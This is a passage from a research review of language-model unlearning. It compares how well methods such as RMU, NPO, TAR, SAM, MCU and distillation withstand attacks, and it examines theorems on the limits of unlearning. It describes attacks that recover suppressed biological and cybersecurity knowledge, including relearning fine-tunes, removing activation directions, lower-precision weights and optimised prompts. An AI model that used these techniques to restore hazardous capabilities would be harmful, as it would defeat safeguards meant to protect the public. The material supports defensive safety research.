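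The ranking of the methods changed with the task. When the model only had to rank the right letter above the other three, unlearning made little difference to the search's success rate. When it had to rank the right letter above every other token in the vocabulary, both methods lowered the success rate a lot. When it had to write the answer, RMU lowered the success rate but NPO raised it above the original model's. On this last task, however, the median compression ratio for biology was 2.50 for the original model, 1.58 for NPO and 1.25 for RMU, so by this measure both methods made answers harder to extract.

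The multiple-choice result, with four options per question, is weak by Feng and colleagues' own standard. The search was given the right answer and optimised a separate five-token prompt for each question. Five tokens can hold about 75 bits and the answer needs only 2, so the search could probably succeed on a model that had never learned the answer. The written answers are more informative because they are longer than the prompts that produce them.

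*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) ranks RMU and NPO in the opposite order to Feng and colleagues. It tested 12 methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured how much of the correct answer remained in the models' written replies. NPO and similar methods left almost none, RMU left an intermediate amount, and ELM left the most. NPO's low score may partly reflect broken text, since the study also found that methods of this type can damage a model's writing more than its multiple-choice scores show. Feng and colleagues used optimised prompts and a different model, so the two results need not conflict, but they show that testing in one format is not enough to tell which method forgets more. Feng and colleagues recommend reporting leakage in several formats side by side.

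### Reading the recovered answers

The 2026 replication also looked at what recovered models write. The researcher removed a direction from the activations of two models, one unlearned with RMU and one with a variant of it. This raised the first model's biology score from 28.0% to 53.9% and the second's from 34.3% to 57.9%. The researcher then had each model write out replies to questions where its answer had changed, and judged whether the reasoning supported the correct option. Questions that each model had answered correctly both before and after the removal served as a control.

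| | RMU, changed | RMU, correct throughout | Variant, changed | Variant, correct throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning supports the answer | 40% | 63% | 47% | 60% |
| Right option, no support in the text | 23% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Contradictory or incoherent | 37% | 37% | 43% | 30% |

Of the recovered answers, 40% to 47% counted as genuine, compared with 60% to 63% in the control group. The control group is a fairer baseline than 100% because the unlearned models often contradicted themselves even on questions that the attack had not affected, whereas the original Llama did so in about 7% of its replies. Much of the incoherence therefore comes from the unlearned models rather than from a failure to recover knowledge.

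Lucky guesses would also produce some unsupported answers. If a model either knows an answer or guesses, a score of 53.9% means that more than a quarter of its correct answers were guesses. The samples were also small. All the percentages fit groups of 30 replies, and in groups that small the difference between 47% and 60% could easily be chance. The replication gives good reason to read a model's replies before concluding that it has recovered knowledge, but the 40% to 47% range is too uncertain to use for adjusting other studies' scores downward.

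### Benchmarks that mislead in both directions

Unlearning can also look successful because the test before any attack is too easy. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82% relied on one set of questions the model should fail and another it should still answer. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31%. They then made small changes to such tests, using only questions an ordinary user might ask.

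One test combined a TOFU question about a forgotten author with one about an author the model should still know. A retrained model answered the second question and made up an answer to the first. The unlearned models tended to treat both authors alike. One refused the whole request, and another, which used a classifier to detect forbidden questions, named both authors correctly.

For WMDP, they took MMLU questions and replaced one wrong option with "SARS-CoV-2", a term common in the forget set. The right answer remained, and the original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better than on the unmodified questions. The RMU model's accuracy fell by 28% across MMLU and by nearly 30% in college biology. The one-point loss on standard MMLU therefore understates how much RMU degrades answers for legitimate users, whose questions may well mention a virus.

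Thaker and colleagues also passed TOFU without unlearning anything. They wrote a filter that withholds any exchange containing a forgotten author's full name. It blocked at least 99.7% of the questions about forgotten authors and let through correct answers to all the others, while the underlying model retained all the information. A published method, ECO, had done well on WMDP in a similar way. Its classifier relied on the word "college" in the sentence that the testing software puts before each MMLU question. Without that sentence, the classifier was right only 37% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

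Automatic metrics can also miss knowledge that survives unlearning. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) found cases on TOFU where the metrics indicated success although the model had only rephrased the sensitive information. The paper calls this "spurious unlearning".

Other faults make unlearning look worse than it is. WMDP includes questions that a model might still answer after losing everything in the forget set, because they depend on other sources. *SHRED* (2026) checked whether any long word from each correct answer appears in the forget set. It found a match for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were coincidences.

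Some of the questions are also harmless. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), human raters judged that 20 of 128 sampled cybersecurity questions tested no dangerous knowledge, such as which command changes a file's permissions. A model that started at 58% and forgot only the dangerous material should then score about

$$\frac{0.25 \times 108 + 0.58 \times 20}{128} \approx 0.30.$$

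The same calculation gives 28% for Zephyr-7B, which started at about 43%. A cybersecurity score a few points above 25% is therefore not evidence that unlearning failed.

A failed attack can also mislead if unlearning has broken the model. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) measured how much unlearning had changed a model's internal representations of the forgotten subject and, separately, of general concepts, then ran a relearning attack on 11 unlearned models. The models unlearned with RMU and a variant of it had changed a lot on the forgotten subject and little on general concepts, and they regained 27 and 30 points of accuracy. A model that has also changed a lot on general concepts may resist the attack only because it is broken. Relearning studies should therefore report general ability both before and after the attack.

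### Which recoveries hold up

These objections apply least to the invented book titles, because no relearning text contained them and the model wrote them out in full. This evidence is still limited, because the model had learned the titles through fine-tuning, not pretraining.

The evidence that hazardous knowledge survived in RMU models is also strong. Training on ten general biology papers, training on a set of maths problems and removing a few directions each restored most of the lost accuracy, and none of these could plausibly have supplied hundreds of answers. Łucki and colleagues also found effective directions without using the original model, so that model could not have supplied the answers, as it could have in the prefix search. All these results are multiple-choice scores, so they show that the information is there but not that the model can explain it.

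The prefix results are weaker evidence because the prefix may raise scores partly by helping the model with the test in general. The NPO and refusal-training results that relied on multiple-choice relearning data are also weaker evidence, as are the results from retraining on the Harry Potter novels.

Deeb and Roger test models on facts that the attacker did not retrain on, which largely avoids the problem that retraining may teach the model the tested facts. The TOFU-MCQ result shows why they also needed a control model that had never learned the birthdays. Without it, they could not have known whether the questions were independent of one another.

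Their design controls less for answer format, because both the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions. Retraining recovered the most when it included the question, the letter and the answer together. The recovery rate of at least 88% therefore measures how well models choose between four options, and it could be much lower for written answers. The Years dataset would make this easy to check, because a model could be asked to write the year Pac-Man came out without being given options. A random guess at a year in the 20th century would be right about 1% of the time.

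## Experiments on methods built to resist relearning

RMU, NPO and gradient difference were not designed to survive fine-tuning, so their failures don't show that every method must fail. Since 2024, researchers have built other methods to resist relearning attacks. Some simulate attacks during unlearning, some change more carefully selected parts of the weights or activations, and some rebuild the network afterwards.

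Even complete removal would not stop an attacker from teaching the model the subject again, so a fair baseline is a model that never saw the hazardous material. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained such models by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. The models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of related text and had no observed loss of other abilities, but they could still use hazardous information supplied in a prompt.

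Let $B_u(s)$ be the smallest attack budget that brings an unlearned model to a score $s$, and $B_0(s)$ the budget that brings a filtered model to the same score. The ratio $B_u(s)/B_0(s)$ is close to 0 if unlearning has only suppressed the knowledge, and 1 if relearning is as slow as learning the subject for the first time. Values in between are possible, so a method could be useful without removing everything. Few studies can calculate the ratio, because doing so requires pretraining the filtered model from scratch.

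### Rehearsing the attack

RepNoise and TAR both appeared in 2024. RepNoise trains a model so that its activations on harmful text resemble random noise, which should leave later fine-tuning little to build on. TAR, short for tampering attack resistance, prepares a model for attacks by simulating them. The training program fine-tunes a copy of the model on hazardous material, measures how much knowledge comes back, and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would recover less. In simplified form, TAR looks for weights that minimise

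$$\mathbb{E}_{A}\big[L_{\mathrm{forget}}(A(\theta))\big] + \lambda L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta),$$

where $A(\theta)$ denotes the weights after a simulated attack $A$, $L_{\mathrm{forget}}$ is small if the model does not show the hazardous knowledge, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the retain term. The average covers only the attacks that the developer simulates. Nothing in this objective directly rewards resistance to an attack of another kind.

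In an outside re-test, RepNoise did not help against Deeb and Roger's attack. Their paper, *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, describes trying several learning rates and keeping the most successful one, as a real attacker would. Later in 2024, Qi and colleagues re-tested both RepNoise and TAR and found that small changes to the attack, such as a different random seed or different fine-tuning code, could defeat them.

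TAR may also weaken a model's general abilities. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used a language model to check whether written replies to WMDP questions contained the correct answer. The original model's replies did so 70% of the time, compared with 16% after RMU and 0% after TAR. However, the TAR model did markedly worse than the RMU model on maths problems and on following written instructions, so part of its drop to 0% probably reflects poorer writing.

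The same study tested latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's activations during unlearning instead of simulating fine-tuning. Adding it to RMU brought no consistent improvement. The researchers suggest that the method protects the model only against changes very similar to those used in training.

### Flattening the loss

Fan and colleagues proposed a more general defence in 2025. An unlearned model may lie in a narrow dip of the forget loss, where a small step in the right direction brings the knowledge back. Sharpness-aware minimisation, or SAM, looks for weights at which forgetting survives every small step:

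$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta+\delta) + \lambda L_{\mathrm{retain}}(\theta).$$

Here $\delta$ is a change to the weights and $\rho$ is the largest change considered. If $\rho$ is small, the inner maximum is approximately $L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta) + \rho\,\lVert\nabla L_{\mathrm{forget}}(\theta)\rVert$, so SAM penalises steep slopes. An attack should progress more slowly at first on a gentler slope. But the protection has a limited radius, and an attacker who trains for longer can move the weights beyond it.

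Combining SAM with NPO may leave a further gap. The slope of the NPO loss shrinks for answers that are already very unlikely, but the slope of the ordinary loss, which an attacker trains with, does not. The NPO loss could therefore be flat where the attacker's loss is still steep.

The evidence on SAM conflicts. In the tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adding SAM to NPO improved resistance both to relearning on the forget set and to fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* found little benefit from SAM when Llama-3.1-8B was retrained on four fifths of the removed facts and tested on the rest. The table gives accuracy before and after that attack, and the lowest MMLU score among the three unlearned models in each row. Accuracy here is the average probability the model gives the correct letter.

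| | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years | Lowest MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| NPO | 23.9%, 57.1% | 25.9%, 66.7% | 27.9%, 63.4% | 51.9% |
| NPO with SAM | 27.7%, 57.7% | 29.2%, 61.9% | 25.8%, 62.9% | 53.4% |
| RMU | 28.7%, 54.6% | 26.7%, 49.8% | 33.0%, 64.3% | 45.5% |
| RMU with SAM | 28.3%, 53.5% | 27.2%, 49.0% | 34.0%, 65.6% | 51.9% |

SAM made a difference of about five points for NPO in biology and almost none elsewhere. In cybersecurity, the NPO model with SAM recovered completely.

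The studies may disagree because they used different attacks. The more favourable study fine-tuned models for a fairly short time on hazardous text. The other trained for longer, on questions in the same format as the test, and reported results from the best stretch of the run. A flat region of limited size would help more against the shorter attack. Both teams also had their own methods to promote. Fan is the first author of the more favourable study, and the other study introduces a rival method.

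### Resistance to one kind of fine-tuning

The tests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct covered twelve unlearning methods in three families. Methods that push the model's output probabilities away from the original model's, such as NPO, generally held up better against short relearning attacks on the forget set, while methods that scramble activations, such as RMU, could hold up better after fine-tuning on an unrelated task.

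The same contrast appeared in Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model. Relearning on the forget set raised WMDP accuracy from 36% to 69% for NPO and from 32% to 79% for RMU. Fine-tuning on maths problems, film reviews or sentence comparisons raised NPO's accuracy to between 53% and 70%, but left RMU's between 32% and 36%. The NPO model had solved none of the maths problems in the GSM8K test, while the RMU model had solved 90%. Some of NPO's apparent recovery may therefore come from repairing the model's general ability.

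This ranking is not well established. The 2026 replication described earlier used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, GSM8K and the same two unlearning methods, but its RMU model recovered much more than its NPO model. The two results must differ because of how the researchers carried out the unlearning or the fine-tuning, and a result that depends on such details is weak evidence about families of methods.

Methods with a built-in defence, including TAR and NPO with SAM, mostly resisted both kinds of fine-tuning better than methods without one. One of them, NPO+IRM, had an advantage on the GSM8K test because its training had already used GSM8K to prepare the model for unrelated fine-tuning. The film reviews and sentence comparisons are fairer tests of that method.

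A badly damaged model can seem robust, so the robustness ranking has to be read alongside general ability. IDK+AP, which trains a model to answer that it doesn't know, ranked above ordinary refusal training for robustness but last of the twelve methods for its balance between forgetting and usefulness.

### Strong against prompts, weak against fine-tuning

In the same study, methods that resisted optimised prompts also tended to resist relearning on the forget set. Testing prompts takes much less compute than fine-tuning, so it would be a convenient substitute, but BLADE is a reason not to rely on it.

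Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, alternate between repairing the model on the retain set and taking a small step of forgetting. If the retain loss rises above a limit, the training program quickly puts more weight on protecting it, and relaxes that protection only slowly. The forget loss is

$$L_{\mathrm{forget}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\; \tau\log V - H(p_t)\big),$$

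where $N$ is the number of tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction at token $t$, a measure of its uncertainty. The number $\tau$, between 0 and 1, sets how uncertain the model must become. Once a prediction is uncertain enough, its contribution to the loss is exactly zero and training leaves it alone.

On TOFU, the benchmark of invented authors, BLADE resisted reworded questions, jailbreak templates and optimised prompts, and the model's general ability was about the same as that of one retrained without the forgotten authors. But it was less resistant when an attacker could fine-tune on the forget set. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues think that training moves the weights just far enough to hide the content, leaving no safety margin.

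This is unsurprising given BLADE's design, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, about 0.2% of the total in a model with 7 billion weights. Switching off the added weights restores the original model. The researchers present this as a convenience for developers, but anyone who received the two sets of weights separately could do the same without fine-tuning.

BLADE's benchmark scores hide this problem because a model can score higher by suppressing answers than by never having learned them. When the task was to forget 1% of the authors, BLADE's combined score for forgetting and usefulness was 0.808, while the model retrained without those authors scored 0.655. The retrained model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, compared with 0.002 for BLADE, and an auditor could use this difference to tell the two apart.

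In the Llama and Qwen study, storing an NPO model's weights at lower precision raised its score on forgotten Harry Potter content from 2.1 to 30.3. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues report the equivalent of 30.3 on the same benchmark for a model retrained without the forget set. If the two evaluations are comparable, the lower precision may have undone excessive suppression without revealing any knowledge that could only come from the books.

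LUNAR, which redirects a model's activations towards "I don't know" answers, also looked robust at first. A 2026 re-test then recovered much of the forgotten content by training the model to get around the redirection and by reversing the redirection.

### Changing the minor components

Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) is based on an explanation of why relearning is so fast. A language model's activations vary a lot along a few directions and only slightly along thousands of others. Principal component analysis finds these directions and ranks them by how much the activations vary along each. The top directions are the dominant components, and the rest are minor components.

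*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* measured how far activations moved along each direction during unlearning, and how far they moved back during relearning. Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be the activations of the original, unlearned and relearned models. The recovery along direction $v_k$ is

$$R_k = \frac{\langle h_u - h_r,\, v_k\rangle}{\langle h_u - h_o,\, v_k\rangle},$$

which is 1 if relearning completely reverses the change and 0 if it reverses none of it. Unlearning mainly moved the dominant components, and relearning often reversed more than 90% of that movement. It reversed much less of the movement along minor components. The pattern was similar for gradient ascent, NPO, RMU and several other methods.

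Under simplifying assumptions about how training changes activations, the paper derives

$$R_k \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along the direction, $T$ is the number of relearning steps and $c$ is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance therefore takes a hundred times as many steps to recover to the same degree. MCU uses this by subtracting the dominant components from the activations before it calculates the unlearning loss, so that training has to change the minor ones.

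MCU does little on its own. It succeeds mostly when combined with CIR, a 2025 method that removes the most common patterns from each weight update. The next table gives accuracy before and after the attack used in the SAM table. The basic unlearning method is MLP Breaking, which disrupts the outputs of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer thought to store facts.

| | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years | Lowest MMLU |
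|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3%, 55.8% | 29.9%, 58.8% | 27.0%, 51.5% | 58.7% |
| With MCU | 26.0%, 52.0% | 29.1%, 57.5% | 29.0%, 49.5% | 60.3% |
| With CIR | 20.2%, 37.2% | 22.1%, 29.7% | 32.7%, 39.4% | 64.6% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2%, 28.5% | 25.9%, 31.4% | 26.6%, 36.9% | 64.3% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9%, 31.6% | 22.8%, 26.4% | 25.9%, 30.9% | 63.8% |

Averaged over the three datasets, CIR lowers accuracy after the attack by 20 points, and MCU lowers it by another 6. The final scores are not far above chance, and the models lose hardly any general ability. No method in the earlier sections did nearly as well under the same kind of attack. MCU's advantage over SAM is less clear than the paper suggests, since SAM with CIR did better than MCU with CIR in cybersecurity.

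Some controls support the explanation. Removing the same number of randomly chosen directions gave no benefit over CIR alone. MCU also lowered post-attack accuracy in Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B on all three datasets. On Llama, it kept its advantage when the researchers compared models with nearly equal accuracy before the attack.

The tests were small, however. A fifth of the 144 biology questions is about 29, so MCU's 3.3-point gain over CIR in biology amounts to about one question. The researchers chose how many dominant components to remove based on accuracy after relearning, so the results may be a little better than they would be on a new dataset. Removing only two components in biology left the model at 36.7% after the attack, which is worse than without MCU.

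More fundamentally, MCU could be hiding each fact separately, a case Deeb and Roger warned their attack might miss. According to the MCU paper, the dominant components carry what different texts have in common, while minor components carry details specific to each text. Retraining on some facts would then reveal little about how the model hides the rest.

The forget set also made unlearning easier than removing a whole subject would be, because it consisted of short statements written from the test questions, including those the attacker never saw. The results therefore apply to facts a developer can list in advance. A developer worried about biological weapons would also want to remove facts they had not thought to list.

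### Unlearning, then distilling

In 2025, Lee and colleagues instead discarded some or all of the old weights. Their method uses distillation, in which a new model, the student, learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Developers already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

Their most informative experiment tested whether a model can behave as if it never learned something while still storing it. They trained one model on material to be kept and material to be forgotten, and another, the oracle, only on the material to be kept. They then fine-tuned the first model until its outputs almost exactly matched the oracle's. No ordinary unlearning method could be expected to do this well, because there is normally no oracle to match. Yet when they trained both models on the material to be forgotten, the fine-tuned model learned it much faster than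 the oracle did. A third model, which started from random weights and was trained to match the oracle, learned it about as slowly as the oracle.

Two models can therefore behave almost identically and still differ greatly in how easily they relearn. The information inequality from the relearning section helps to explain why. Let $O$ be the teacher's outputs, $D$ the text used for distillation, $K$ the removed knowledge and $\theta_s$ the student's weights. If the student starts from random weights, then

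$$I(K;\theta_s) \le I(K;O,D).$$

Unless the student starts from the old weights, it cannot contain more information about $K$ than it gets from the outputs and the text. If it does start from the old weights, it can also keep whatever information about $K$ those weights contain.

The practical method first unlearns in the ordinary way and then distils the result into a network with random weights. Lee and colleagues tested it on small models that had to forget Korean but keep English, or forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. With each of three unlearning methods, the distilled model resisted relearning better than the unlearned one. In some cases it came close to a model trained on filtered data, a comparison that most other studies don't include.

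The student's resistance to relearning depends on how thoroughly unlearning suppressed the targeted knowledge or ability in the teacher. A teacher that still gives a little probability to a name it was meant to forget can pass that name on, even through harmless sentences. When RMU only weakly suppressed arithmetic in the teacher, the student relearned it quickly. In another experiment, a teacher unlearned the ability to tell stories involving trees, but its student was still vulnerable to relearning.

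Distilling into a new network takes a large part of the compute used for the original training. To reduce this, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO, which damages the unlearned model's weights by shrinking them and adding random noise, then distils until the model has regained 95% of the teacher's performance on the material to be kept. More noise made relearning slower but increased the compute needed for recovery, and the relationship was roughly linear.

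One critic estimated that closing half of the gap to a filtered model took about 30% of the computation needed to train from scratch. The researchers replied that this figure should not be taken as exact, since large developers may distil more efficiently and could aim the noise at particular weights. They also tried UNDO on WMDP with Gemma-2-2B. The model became more resistant to relearning, but they struggled to restore its general performance, which they blamed on limited data and computing power.

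One of the researchers later concluded, much more broadly, that unlearning can take little compute or be robust but probably not both, at least in ordinary networks, because a capability is spread over weights that also support many others. The experiments show only that training a model to produce the right outputs can leave the old knowledge in place. CIR and MCU constrain how the weights and activations change, an approach that matching an oracle's outputs does not test. If the CIR and MCU results hold up, they would be evidence against the researcher's conclusion, because both methods take far less compute than pretraining.

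### Attackers who adapt

The MCU paper also tests an attack designed specifically for MCU. The attacker has the original model and trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's activations on four fifths of the removed facts. The table gives accuracy on the other fifth before and after the attack.

| | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.2%, 58.6% | 35.1%, 64.7% |
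| MLP Breaking with CIR | 19.1%, 35.8% | 20.5%, 31.8% |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.8%, 28.7% | 23.9%, 28.0% |

The paper calls this a stronger threat than ordinary retraining because it directly targets the changes that MCU makes to the activations. In cybersecurity, however, ordinary retraining was the stronger attack, bringing the MCU model to 31.6%, compared with 28.7% here. A more realistic attacker would have only the unlearned weights but would know how MCU works, and could look for the hidden facts one at a time. The paper leaves prompt-based attacks to future work, though they are a natural way to test for facts that are hidden separately.

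So far, robustness seems to be a matter of how much work relearning takes. UNDO shows this most directly, since its developers can make relearning slower by using more computation. The formula behind MCU also predicts slower recovery along minor components, although the paper argues that even long training on related facts could not fully restore them. Even models trained on filtered data can eventually learn the subject. A method can therefore fail the strict test of removal and still force an attacker to find more data or train for longer.

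It is much less certain how much harder these methods make relearning for a determined attacker. RepNoise and TAR lost much of their apparent protection when other researchers varied the attack, and SAM's benefit for NPO nearly disappeared under longer retraining. CIR has the best record because another team also found a large benefit, though that team used the developers' questions and much of their test procedure. The favourable results for MCU and distillation still come only from the people who proposed those methods.

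## What the impossibility theorems prove

Only a proof could show that every unlearning method must fail, because experiments can only show that particular methods do. Several papers prove limits on unlearning, and one has "impossibility" in its title. Their assumptions differ a good deal, and none of the proofs is about an attacker trying to recover hazardous knowledge.

### Training order and the retrained reference

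Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, start from the classical goal of matching the retrained reference. If $f_u$ and $f_r$ are the predictions of the unlearned model and the reference on test inputs $x_1,\dots,x_m$, retrain equivalence requires

$$d = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lVert f_u(x_i)-f_r(x_i)\rVert^2 \le \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. They ask whether a local algorithm, one that uses only gradients computed on the forget set, can achieve this without knowing the order in which the model learned its data. Order matters because developers train language models in stages, such as general text, then instructions, then refusals.

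The proof uses linear regression. Each training stage fits the weights $\theta$ to a dataset with inputs $X$ and labels $y$, and penalises movement away from the previous weights, by minimising $\lVert X\theta-y\rVert^2+\mu\lVert\theta-\theta_{\text{prev}}\rVert^2$. In an invented case with two weights, dataset A has one example, with input $(1,0)$ and label 1, and dataset B has one example, with input $(1,1)$ and label 0. Both weights start at zero, and $\mu=1$. Training on A and then B gives the weights $(\tfrac13,-\tfrac16)$, while B and then A gives $(\tfrac12,0)$.

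Now suppose the developer wants either model to forget A. The reference, trained on B alone, has weights $(0,0)$ whichever order the developer originally used. Gradient ascent with step size $\eta$ raises the squared error on A. When we subtract one model's update from the other's, the label cancels, and the difference $\Delta$ between their weights changes by

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (I+M)\,\Delta_t, \qquad M=\frac{2\eta}{k}X_U^{\top}X_U,$$

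where $X_U$ contains the $k$ inputs in the forget set and $I$ is the identity matrix. With $\eta=0.05$, the matrix $I+M$ multiplies the difference in the first weight by 1.1 at each step and leaves the difference in the second weight alone.

| Steps of gradient ascent | A then B | B then A | Difference in first weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.333, −0.167) | (0.500, 0) | 0.167 |
| 4 | (0.024, −0.167) | (0.268, 0) | 0.244 |
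| 7 | (−0.299, −0.167) | (0.026, 0) | 0.325 |
| 20 | (−3.485, −0.167) | (−2.364, 0) | 1.121 |

No fixed number of steps works for both models. The model trained on B and then A comes very close to the reference after seven steps and then moves away. The other model comes closest after about four steps, but its second weight stays wrong because the gradient on A never changes it.

The general theorem covers linear models with many weights. Beyond a certain number of steps, the distance between the two models' predictions is at least $C(1+\rho)^{2t}$, where $C$ and $\rho$ are positive constants that depend on the data. Two models within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the same reference can be at most $4\varepsilon$ apart, so once the distance exceeds $4\varepsilon$, at least one model is outside the tolerance.

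The exponential growth is less striking than it sounds, because gradient ascent in this setting eventually ruins any model, as the last row of the table suggests, and developers stop long before then. I think it is more useful to know that the difference between the weights never shrinks, so treating both models identically cannot undo the effect of training order. NPO's updates shrink as an answer becomes unlikely, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

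Yu and colleagues therefore tested language models. They fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, in four stages: instructions, TOFU's invented authors, maths problems and refusals of unsafe requests. The refusals were the forget set. They trained four versions of each model, placing the refusals first, second, third or last and keeping the other three stages in the same order, so all four versions should have the same reference.

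One pass of gradient ascent on Llama-3.1-8B lowered the average log-probability of the refusals by 14.9 if the model had learned them first and by 2.9 if it had learned them last. With NPO, it fell by 2.2 and 0.7. In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the model forgot the refusals most slowly when it had learned them last. Both exceptions in the paper's table used SimNPO, though only one is mentioned in the text. In the two largest models, the effect of unlearning on maths accuracy also differed by more than 20 percentage points between training orders.

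Training order also affected how far forgetting spread. In a smaller experiment, Llama-3.2-3B learned a refusal and two phrasings of an unsafe reply, in each of the six possible orders, and then unlearned one of the phrasings, the target. The other phrasing also became much less likely only in the two orders where the target came first. A method tested on one model may therefore give a different result on another that learned the same material in a different order.

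From these results, Yu and colleagues conclude that an algorithm can have at most two of three properties: using only forget-set gradients, working without knowledge of training order, and matching the retrained reference. This conclusion is broader than their theorem, which covers gradient ascent in a linear model. They also exclude methods that use retain data, methods that prepare for unlearning during training, and certified methods with stronger access to the model or data. RMU, gradient difference and the version of NPO that Łucki and colleagues attacked all use retain data, so the theorem does not explain why those methods failed.

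### What a model would have to remember

A result in *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, October 2026) covers every unlearning algorithm that receives only the trained model and the forget set, whether or not it uses gradients. The paper calls this forget-only unlearning. It is difficult because two datasets can produce the same model but require different models after the same deletion.

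Suppose a very simple learner is given numbers labelled positive or negative and places its boundary at the lowest positive number. The boundary is 3 whether the positive numbers are 3, 5 and 8 or 3, 7 and 8. Retraining without the 3 would move the boundary to 5 in the first case and 7 in the second. A forget-only algorithm receives the same model and the same deletion request in both cases, so it cannot reliably produce the right boundary for both.

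The theorem measures how far the results of unlearning are from those of retraining with $\varepsilon$, a bound on the Rényi divergence between the two probability distributions, which is zero if they are identical. It also requires that the algorithm leave a model roughly unchanged when nobody asks it to delete anything. Without that condition, an algorithm could pass by always producing the same useless model. If $N$ datasets produce the same trained model but have well-separated retraining targets, then

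$$\varepsilon \ge \log N + \frac{1}{\gamma}\log(1-u), \qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the order of the divergence, and $u$ is an upper bound on the probability that a retrained model lands far from its target after an empty deletion request. The proof uses the fact that the algorithm has the same output distribution in all $N$ cases. Because the $N$ targets are separate, their probabilities sum to at most 1, so at least one target has probability at most $1/N$. A companion bound grows without limit as $u$ approaches zero.

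Hard-margin support vector machines separate two classes with the widest possible gap. For these models, the targets can be arbitrarily far apart, so no forget-only algorithm that meets the usefulness condition can guarantee any fixed, finite $\varepsilon$ for every dataset and deletion request.

A learner can avoid this problem by storing its whole training set in the model, because the unlearning algorithm can then read out the remaining data and retrain. Radić and colleagues therefore also ask how much a model must store. For a boundary learner with $n$ examples drawn from $N$ possible positions, the boundary alone carries $\log_2(N/n)$ bits about the data. If users can delete up to $m$ examples, near-exact forget-only unlearning requires the model to store about $m$ times as many bits. With 1,000 examples, 1,024,000 positions and up to 100 deletions, the model must store about 1,000 bits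 instead of 10.

The missing information can be as simple as the number of training examples. Suppose ridge regression with penalty $\lambda$ fits one coefficient to a category in which the labels $+1$ and $-1$ are equally common. The coefficient is zero however many examples there are. If someone deletes one positive example, the correct coefficient becomes $-1/(1+\lambda)$ if the category originally had one pair of labels, and $-1/(3+\lambda)$ if it had two. A model that stores only the zero doesn't contain enough information to determine which is correct.

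In these examples, unlearning fails because the model has lost information about the data it should keep, rather than because it retains information about the data it should forget. The result is therefore more relevant to a person's right to have their data deleted than to removing hazardous knowledge. It also poses a problem for privacy, because a model would have to store more about everyone's data to delete one person's properly.

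Radić and colleagues do not claim that forget-only unlearning is impossible for language models. These models memorise a good deal of their training data, but it is an open question whether they memorise the information that unlearning would need, and whether an algorithm could use it. The bounds also concern guarantees that hold for every dataset and request, and nobody has yet worked out the bounds for modern architectures.

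### Why fine-tuned knowledge can be free to remove

Earlier experiments suggested that knowledge from fine-tuning is easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining. Chew and colleagues offer a proof of this difference. They score a model separately on the target knowledge and on the knowledge it should keep, and count forgetting as successful once the target score falls below a threshold.

The proof for fine-tuned knowledge is short. If the model did not have the knowledge before fine-tuning, the developer can go back to the earlier weights. Chew and colleagues count this as no loss because they compare the result with the model before fine-tuning. A developer might disagree, since going back also removes anything useful that the model learned in the same fine-tuning.

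For pretrained knowledge, let $\theta_0$ be the original weights and $\gamma$ the amount by which the target score must fall. (This $\gamma$ is unrelated to the one in the previous theorem.) The proof makes three assumptions about models near $\theta_0$:

- The target score changes by at most $K$ per unit of movement in the weights.
- A small movement can improve the retained score at a rate of at most $\varepsilon_0$, because the model is already close to its best.
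- Moving a distance $r$ in any direction also carries a penalty of at least $\mu r^2/2$ on the retained score.

The first assumption means that the weights must move at least $\gamma/K$. Over that distance, the penalty outweighs any possible improvement, provided that $\varepsilon_0<\mu\gamma/(2K)$. The loss of retained knowledge is then at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2}-\frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K} > 0.$$

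The result depends almost entirely on the third assumption, which Chew and colleagues themselves call strong. Under this assumption, the developer cannot change the weights in any direction without harming the retained knowledge. Selective unlearning methods try to find directions that avoid this harm, so the assumption settles much of the question in advance. It also conflicts with the picture behind Yu and colleagues' theorem, in which models have so many weights that changing them in many directions has a negligible effect on predictions.

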